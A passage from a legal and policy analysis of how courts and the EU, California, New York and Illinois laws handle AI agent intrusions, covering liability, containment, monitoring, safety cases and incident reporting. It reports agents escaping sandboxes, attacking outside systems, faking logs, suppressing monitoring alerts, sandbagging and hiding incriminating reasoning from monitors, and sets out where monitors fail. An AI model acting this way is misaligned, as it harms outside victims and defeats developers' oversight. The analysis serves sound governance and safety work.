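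Suppose an intrusion costs its victim $10 million, but the developer's conduct carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the developer could pay at most $100 billion, the other $900 billion would go uncompensated. A thousandth of that is $900 million, roughly the right amount to add as punitive damages.

American courts would be unlikely to award these punitive damages today. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness is not enough. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 90 times the compensation. Judges may consider the harm that the conduct could have caused, but the size of the award depends almost entirely on the 1 in 1,000 chance. If an expert for the developer persuaded the jury that the chance was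 1 in a million, the award would fall to $900,000.

The proposal still addresses a gap in the other remedies. The July attack did limited damage, so ordinary compensation would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, regardless of how much danger the attack revealed. But punitive damages would have little effect on the firm worth $5 million, which could not pay them, and California does not allow insurance to cover them.

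### Modified open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. One person might remove its refusals to hack, another might package the result as an agent, and a business might then deploy that agent. The original developer cannot monitor the copies, correct them or switch them off. The developer's licence may disclaim liability, but the disclaimer does not bind the victim of an intrusion, just as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do not.

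If such an agent causes a $10 million loss, a jury might assign 20% of the fault to the original developer, 50% to the person who removed the safeguards and 30% to the deployer. The person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous, penniless or abroad. If they can't be made to pay, the victim would lose $5 million under several liability. Some states instead divide the unpaid share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault, which would raise the developer's share to $4 million and the deployer's to $6 million.

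One argument for holding the original developer liable for someone else's changes is that it can foresee them, since people routinely remove safeguards from published models and publication cannot be undone. But making the developer pay for every later misuse could end the free release of models that researchers and small companies rely on. A reasonable compromise would judge the developer on what it could do before release, such as testing how well the model hacks once its refusals are removed. The European Union's product liability directive makes a company that substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

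The deployer is often the easiest defendant to reach, and it could have chosen a model that its developer still supports. Its insurance may cover only the original version of the model. An individual who runs a modified model at home may have no insurance, and compulsory insurance is hard to enforce against someone who needs only a computer and a downloaded model.

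## Duties to contain, monitor and stop agents, and whether they can be met

A government that requires precautions must choose which ones to require and, like an insurer, be able to check that they exist. Developers, government testers and outside experts recommend many of the same measures, but how well those measures work on the most capable models is much less certain.

### What a regulator could check

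A duty of control would have to begin long before a model's release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that developers run their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists the dangers of this period as including harmful actions by autonomous systems, theft and misuse by insiders. Yet in May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered internal use only "in some cases".

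| Measure | What it involves | What a regulator could check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environment | Agents run on machines cut off from the internet and the company's other systems | Results of recent attempts to break out, using the developer's strongest model | The wall has a flaw that nobody knows about |
| Limits on network access and credentials | Each agent can reach only what its task needs | The list of permitted destinations and accounts, with a reason for each | Agents find other people's credentials |
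| Logs | A complete record that agents cannot alter | Whether a sample of the record matches separate network data | Nobody reads the record |
| Monitoring of internal and public use | Software watches agents and alerts people | How many planted violations reach a person, and how fast | The software misses new kinds of misbehaviour |
| Human approval | A person agrees before a risky action, such as publishing code | Who approved a sample of requests, and how long they spent | People approve without reading |
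| Power to halt a run | A named person can stop the agents at any hour | An unannounced drill, with a stopwatch | The person sees no reason to stop |
| Safety case | A reasoned argument, with evidence, that a run is safe | Who reviewed it, and whether anyone revised it after an incident | Good writing covers for weak evidence |

Some of these checks need little new technology. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A regulator could require a developer to run a similar benchmark before each major test.

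Logs need more care because the July agents tried to fake the record of their own actions. Degioanni, the founder of Sysdig, told Live Science that people should monitor agents through sources that nobody can modify, rather than rely on the agents' own reports. OpenAI now recommends storage that blocks any change to a file once it is saved, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

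The power to halt a training run depends on someone's willingness to use it. Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would help when staff miss an alert, but it would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff saw an alert and advised that the run could continue.

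### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill people. Britain, for example, made offshore oil companies write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers write safety cases too, and noted that these could inform decisions about internal use.

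A safety case for restarting OpenAI's tests on 7 July might have claimed that no agent could harm a system outside the company. That claim would have required evidence that the sandbox would hold, or that someone would notice an escape and stop the run in time. But agents had taken control of the package store only days earlier, and OpenAI had assigned its monitoring to other work. Nobody could honestly have made the argument, but someone trying to make it might have warned the company's leaders about the danger.

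OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, accepts much of this. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model brings new complexity. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case, and for any incident, in their performance reviews.

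As The Indian Express notes, these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. The July attack came from a capability test, so a law modelled on the guidelines would have to mention tests explicitly to cover a similar attack.

Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. A developer that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to assume the same. A regulator would therefore learn more by independently testing a few of the claims than by reading the whole document.

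### Fixed measures, outcomes or reasonable care

A law can require specific measures, require a particular outcome or impose a general duty of reasonable care. OpenAI's legal position after July would differ under each.

Fixed rules, such as a ban on direct internet access for agents under test, give developers certainty, and an inspector can check them quickly. But a developer can easily comply while a danger remains somewhere the rule doesn't mention, such as a shared package store. Under such a ban, OpenAI could have argued that it complied, because its sandbox had no direct internet access. Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. AISI used to let agents under test use the open internet because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough, and a legislature would probably take longer to amend a rule.

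If the law had instead forbidden developers to let their agents enter outside systems without permission, OpenAI would clearly have broken it, however the agents got out. This rule would not need rewriting for each new model. But it would give developers little practical guidance, and a company with poor controls would comply until one of its agents entered an outside system without permission. A developer could also evade the rule by not looking for intrusions, since several victims in 2026 learned of theirs only because the developer told them.

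A duty of reasonable care is the least likely to become outdated, because what counts as reasonable changes with events. A developer also cannot satisfy it just by following the letter of a rule. But it is the least certain duty, because OpenAI and a regulator might argue for years over whether the company's repairs in early July were enough.

Legislators should probably write into law only the measures that are likely to last, such as tamper-proof logs and a named person who can halt a run. An agency could then update the technical requirements every year or so, and the general duty would cover whatever the agency had missed. The agency would need engineers who can tell when its rules are out of date, which even specialists find hard.

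### The UK institute's own incident

In the same month as the Hugging Face attack, agents that AISI was testing also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking filters, as OpenAI had in its July test.

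In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none in the other five models' 44 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. The project's human maintainer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

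Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so no one should expect the same rate of nine runs in 43 elsewhere. No agent escaped from a sandbox, because AISI had opened the connection itself, and Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given that connection and the lack of filters. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed. AISI does not yet know how far the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

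AISI could stop its agents quickly once it knew of the incident, but it had no system for watching the test as it ran. The agents' actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security tools flagged unusual traffic. AISI then ended every run within an hour. It is now building a monitoring system that can block actions, tightening its network controls and adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an outside review by METR, but the two were still discussing the scope when AISI published its report.

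If a specialist government tester can make this mistake, others will too. That is a reason to set written minimum standards and to avoid punishing a first failure severely.

### Two tests that disagreed about GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built simulations, based partly on what it had learned from such incidents, to test whether OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra would behave the same way. The simulations involved no live systems, and the filters were again off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others would install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state clearly that only local targets were in scope, Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally.

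OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports how often models attacked the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task. OpenAI set traps based on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the July attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

Both results can be correct, because OpenAI was looking for a repeat of the failure it had just spent weeks trying to fix, while AISI was looking for a different one. In a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's result also has a weakness, because Astra may have behaved differently when it detected signs of a simulation. Still, if a law had let developers choose their own tests, those tests would have shown the improvement but could easily have missed the attacks.

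AISI's simulation also shows how human approval can fail. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A duty to obtain approval is therefore useful only if a person who understands the request answers it, and if silence or a vague answer counts as a refusal.

In December AISI published results from a harder test, in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network with no planted way in. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's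 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The result matters for containment because a developer's research network is also a defended company network, with a capable model already inside it. But AISI's network was small, had some standard protections switched off, and had no security staff to respond. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. On this evidence, isolation alone may not hold for long, so a developer also needs people and software to detect when it fails.

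### Five hundred hours a day

According to Krishnan, METR president Chris Painter told the Senate hearing in September that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail. Painter said companies therefore have AI systems supervise the agents.

Suppose a developer runs 30,000 agents and each takes 1,000 actions a day. That number of agents is plausible, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands in July. Having a person review each of the 30 million actions for ten seconds would take more than 83,000 hours a day, which would require about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts.

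If software did the first reading, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 actions would still produce 3,000 false alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing each day's alerts would take 500 hours, the work of about 63 people.

A frontier developer can afford 63 reviewers. The bigger problem is that more than 99% of the alerts they read would be false. If one action in a million is a real violation, there are 30 violations a day, and software that catches 90% of them adds 27 real alerts to the 3,000 false ones. People who see that many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously. The developer could make the software less sensitive, but it would then miss more real violations. All these rates are assumptions, and a false-alarm rate ten times higher would require ten times as many reviewers.

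Pausing an agent first and reviewing it afterwards takes up little working time. If every false alert froze one agent for half an hour, the average agent would lose three minutes a day. If each false alert instead froze an entire run of 1,000 agents for half an hour, the run would be paused about two-thirds of the time, because a false alert would come after roughly every 14 minutes of work. But the July agents worked together, so freezing one would have left hundreds of others attacking Hugging Face. A developer therefore has to decide in advance which alerts should stop the whole run.

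OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that its monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may then have to review the interrupted action before the agent continues. This may also shift some responsibility onto users who don't understand what they are approving.

A law that required only "human oversight" of agents would either be impossible to obey or be satisfied by a tired employee clicking through alerts. A better law would specify which decisions a person must make. Before a run starts, people can decide what agents may access, and after a serious alert they can decide whether to restart it. They can also approve rare and risky actions. If one action in 100,000 needed approval, the developer in the example would handle 300 requests a day, or 50 hours of work at ten minutes each. Software would have to monitor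 the rest, and the regulator would measure how much it misses.

### Models that reveal less

Monitoring software relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work, and this reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

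OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depend even partly on written reasoning, a model that writes down less of its reasoning will receive fewer flags however it behaves.

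This creates a problem for any duty to monitor, because a developer could install the best available software, pass every inspection, and still see less of what each new model is doing. To address this, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers agree on capability limits and that a company wanting to pass the first one should show, above all, that it can still monitor its model. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its scores, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

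### What the companies changed, and who has checked

OpenAI's changes are the best documented. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing permissions. It also began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and they should pause the activity if they cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring increases the computing power needed for this work by 20%.

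The new containment failed about a month later, on 20 September, when a mistake in the network settings let a model in training reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. In October, OpenAI found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A law that relied on only one of these protections would have failed once that autumn.

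OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of its research systems, and it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. It has also built a "Control Room" that it says can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order. That is impressive if true, but it does not make people decide faster to give the order. In July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs.

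Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, so the delay is not evidence that the company has fixed the causes of its own intrusions.

Almost all of this information comes from the companies. OpenAI's decisions may go to its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither is independent of OpenAI. METR did not assess the company's safeguards when it investigated the July attack. AISI tested Astra with the hacking filters switched off, so its results are better evidence about the model than about OpenAI's protections. AISI has also tried to defeat frontier developers' internal monitors, but it published its early lessons on 23 July, before OpenAI made these changes. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly reported timing the Control Room or counting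 how many planted violations its monitors miss, though an inspector with legal access could do both in a few days.

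## What the European Union, California, New York and Illinois already require

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier developer's model and test it. California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on developers' own written disclosures, although Illinois will add a yearly outside audit in 2028. Lawmakers completed all four laws before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and the attack does not fit the laws' definitions well.

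### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to affect public health, safety, security or rights across the European market. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A Californian developer has these duties once it places such a model on the European market. The Act does not cover military systems.

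The main provision is Article 55, which took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. They must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack, but this duty does not require them to contain agents. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

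The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, turns that phrase into deadlines. They run from the day a developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

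BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* highlights the two shortest deadlines for reporting incidents, which are the most relevant to hacking. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that has not signed must still report incidents, but it has more room to argue about which delays are "undue".

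Signatories must update the AI Office every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). They must also watch media reports and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in an incident. That duty could have helped in July, because any developer running large hacking tests had a reason to check its logs once Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker.

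The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, doubts whether this will hold in practice. If it does hold, European developers have less reason to hide incidents than OpenAI has in California, where the state may seek a penalty for each one.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could pay €600 million. The Commission has to show that the breach was intentional or negligent. Because negligence is enough, it does not face the problem of proving intent that blocks most hacking prosecutions.

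### Does the EU Act cover an intrusion during testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The most serious intrusions of 2026 all happened during training or testing.

On a plain reading, the research model behind most of the July attack fell outside the Act because OpenAI never meant to release it, and no amount of damage would have changed that. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models on the European market, and the European Commission lists pre-release research among the exemptions.

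Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with such a broad exemption. Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development, and Recital 115, which is explanatory text, covers serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". LexisNexis cites a paper in which the European Commission accepts that some duties relate to the development stage. Signatories of the Code also promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

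The most likely way to reconcile these provisions is that a developer has to account for how it built a model only if the model reaches the market. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's server in March, while its model is in training, and the developer releases the model in June. The developer would have no duty to report the break-in in March. But if it had signed the Code, it would have to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before the release, and that report would almost certainly have to include the break-in. If the developer instead abandoned the model in May, the AI Office might never learn of the break-in.

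The exemption may also end before a public release. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a developer can put a system into service by making it available to its own staff in the EU. He calls this an open question and accepts that testing before any internal deployment is arguably exempt. His argument would therefore apply to the July research model only if OpenAI's European staff were already using it in their work, and nothing public suggests they were.

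OpenAI could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work with small quantities in controlled conditions. OpenAI ran the July test to find out what safeguards it needed, which looks more like product development than scientific research. The conditions were not controlled either, because tens of thousands of agents had a route to the internet.

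Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to check that it meets the Act's requirements. The July agents' accidental escape was not such a trial, even though they acted in the real world.

OpenAI's position is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. If Sol was already on the European market, OpenAI was no longer testing it before release, and Article 55 applied. Article 55 covers models, and switching off the hacking filters around Sol did not change the model, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it said that Sol without the filters was a different system from the one it sold. The Act may therefore have covered only those agents, although all the agents in the attack were working together.

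### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how the developer handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including outside testing, incident response and the risks of internal use. One internal-use risk the law lists is a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which the July agents were trying to do.

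But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

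Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 defines as:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

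According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. A developer that loses control of hundreds of agents therefore does not have to report it if nobody is hurt and the agents did not deceive the developer.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger to life, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports.

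Under SB 53, members of the public can also report incidents to the state, and a developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for telling the Attorney General about a serious danger or a breach of the law. An engineer who had disagreed with OpenAI's decision in June to let its test continue might have had this protection, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that OpenAI was breaking SB 53.

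Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or no more than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under the EU Act, the same company could be fined €15 million or more.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit, but two other California bills from 2025 deal with who might carry one out. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state approve private expert bodies to certify developers' safety practices. An early version gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage, which could have left some victims of an intrusion worse off. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. As first drafted, neither bill would have required developers to contain their agents or report more incidents.

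### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. It would have banned developers from releasing a model they determined posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

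The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of SB 53's definitions and drops the ban. The maximum penalties are now $1 million and $3 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

New York's reporting deadline is still stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying a formal decision. New York is also setting up an office, funded by large developers, that can write further rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. The office could respond to a new kind of incident faster than a legislature, although it is unclear how far it could go beyond the Act's definitions.

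Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour deadline and uses nearly the same definitions. According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, the governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026 and incident reporting begins on 1 January 2027. From that date, large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. The duty to publish a framework begins a year later.

Illinois's main addition is an audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require an audit from frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all reasonably necessary material,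 but can require the auditor to work in its offices and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the company has met the requirements for its framework and public reports, and whether its internal controls work, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The required audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the law. Even state officials are entitled only to the redacted report, so a developer could withhold the details of a failed control on security grounds.

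| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | California's thresholds, for models with a link to New York | California's thresholds |
| Internal use | Disputed | Covered by the framework; regular summaries to the state | Covered by the framework; regular summaries to the state | Covered by the framework from 2028; regular summaries to the state |
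| Control duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework, from 2028 |
| Reporting deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Outside audit | No yearly audit, but the Commission can test models | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
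| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

### Would these laws have prevented the July attack?

SB 53 was in force in July, and OpenAI easily passes its revenue threshold. The law did not forbid OpenAI from switching off its hacking filters, connecting the agents to a shared package store or restarting the test after the June escape. If the research model also passed the computing-power threshold, OpenAI would have broken the law only by departing from its own published framework. In May, that framework covered internal use only "in some cases", so the Attorney General would have to show that the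 test was one of them.

The Attorney General could argue instead that the framework was incomplete, because SB 53 requires every large developer to describe how it manages risks from internal use. OpenAI's best reply is that the requirement covers only catastrophic risks, so a framework can reasonably leave out uses that could never cause a catastrophe. That argument would be hard to make about a test of how well an unfiltered model can hack.

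New York's and Illinois's laws would have led to much the same result if they had been in force. New York's might not have applied if nobody developed or ran the research model in the state. An Illinois auditor might have noticed before July that OpenAI was running its monitoring software on other work, but a yearly audit could easily have come too late.

The EU Act goes further because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks, not just follow their own plans. For Sol, the Commission could have asked whether OpenAI's containment was adequate even if it matched what the company had promised, but in July the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. The Act probably required nothing of OpenAI for the research model.

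### Would OpenAI have had to report it?

Deception is the only reporting category in the three American laws that plausibly covers the July attack. The attack injured nobody, so it was not reportable as a loss of control, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The facts partly fit that category. Agents tried to disguise their cheating and faked records of their actions. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that provoke deception probably does not apply. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the company, and that none of the faked entries it observed reached the logs available to its monitors. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. It seems to have an arguable case when hundreds of agents cooperate to break into a company.

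If the attack was reportable and the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials, a report was due in California by 4 August. A 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, but that was not a report to the state. In the autumn, OpenAI discovered that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. This may fit the deception category better, since those agents were interfering with the company's real monitoring.

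New York's original bill would have made it easier to decide whether the July attack was reportable. According to National Law Review, the bill's reportable events included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorised use of a frontier model. The attack clearly involved a failure of controls, though the bill also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

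If Sol was on the European market, the Code would have required OpenAI to report Sol's part in the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach by about 25 July. Without the Code, OpenAI could have argued that the attack was not a "serious incident" under the Act, because nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's best answer would be that the agents copied private data, which may have breached European rules protecting fundamental rights.

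None of the four laws requires the developer to tell the victim. A developer that reported an intrusion to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days would have met its duty under SB 53 even if the server's owner never found out. Data-breach laws may require notice to people whose personal information was exposed, but they would not cover an organisation that lost only program code.

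The deadlines also start only when the developer has some knowledge of the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, and none of these deadlines would have expired in that time. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report less often than a careful one without breaking the reporting rules. New York and Illinois reduce this advantage slightly, because a developer that has the facts cannot claim it failed to draw the obvious conclusion, but someone at the company still has to learn those facts.

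### Should developers write their own rules?

The three states mostly let each developer write its own safety plan and penalise it for breaking the plan. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as a way to gather evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology". Developers know their systems better than legislators do, and can change a plan within weeks when a new model makes it obsolete. Publishing the plans also lets outsiders compare companies and criticise weak plans. Since SB 53, a developer that quietly ignores its safety policy risks a penalty.

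The main drawback is that a company can comply more easily by promising less. Its lawyers have good reason to replace "we will stop the test" with "we may consider stopping the test". SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 a weaker sequel to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under SB 1047, developers could not have begun training a model until they had the ability to shut it down completely. That ability would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's shutdown missed one version of the research model.

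New York's abandoned ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI wasn't releasing the research model. The states could keep their flexible frameworks and add a few minimum duties that also apply to internal testing, such as having a working way to shut an agent down and promptly notifying the owner of any system it enters.

### Enforcement so far

By late 2026, none of the four governments was publicly known to have penalised a frontier developer under these laws. The European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only a few months, and models on the European market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. New York and Illinois could not enforce their laws before 2027. Federal law may still override the states' rules.

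California could have sued OpenAI under SB 53 but has so far used other laws. Its November lawsuit, under public nuisance and unfair-competition law, seeks $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. The state probably chose those laws because under SB 53 the Attorney General can seek only money, not a court order to change OpenAI's tests. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful business practice.

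The first official figures on reported incidents should come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report from January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three states will combine and anonymise the incidents in their reports, so readers may not be able to tell whether OpenAI reported the July attack.

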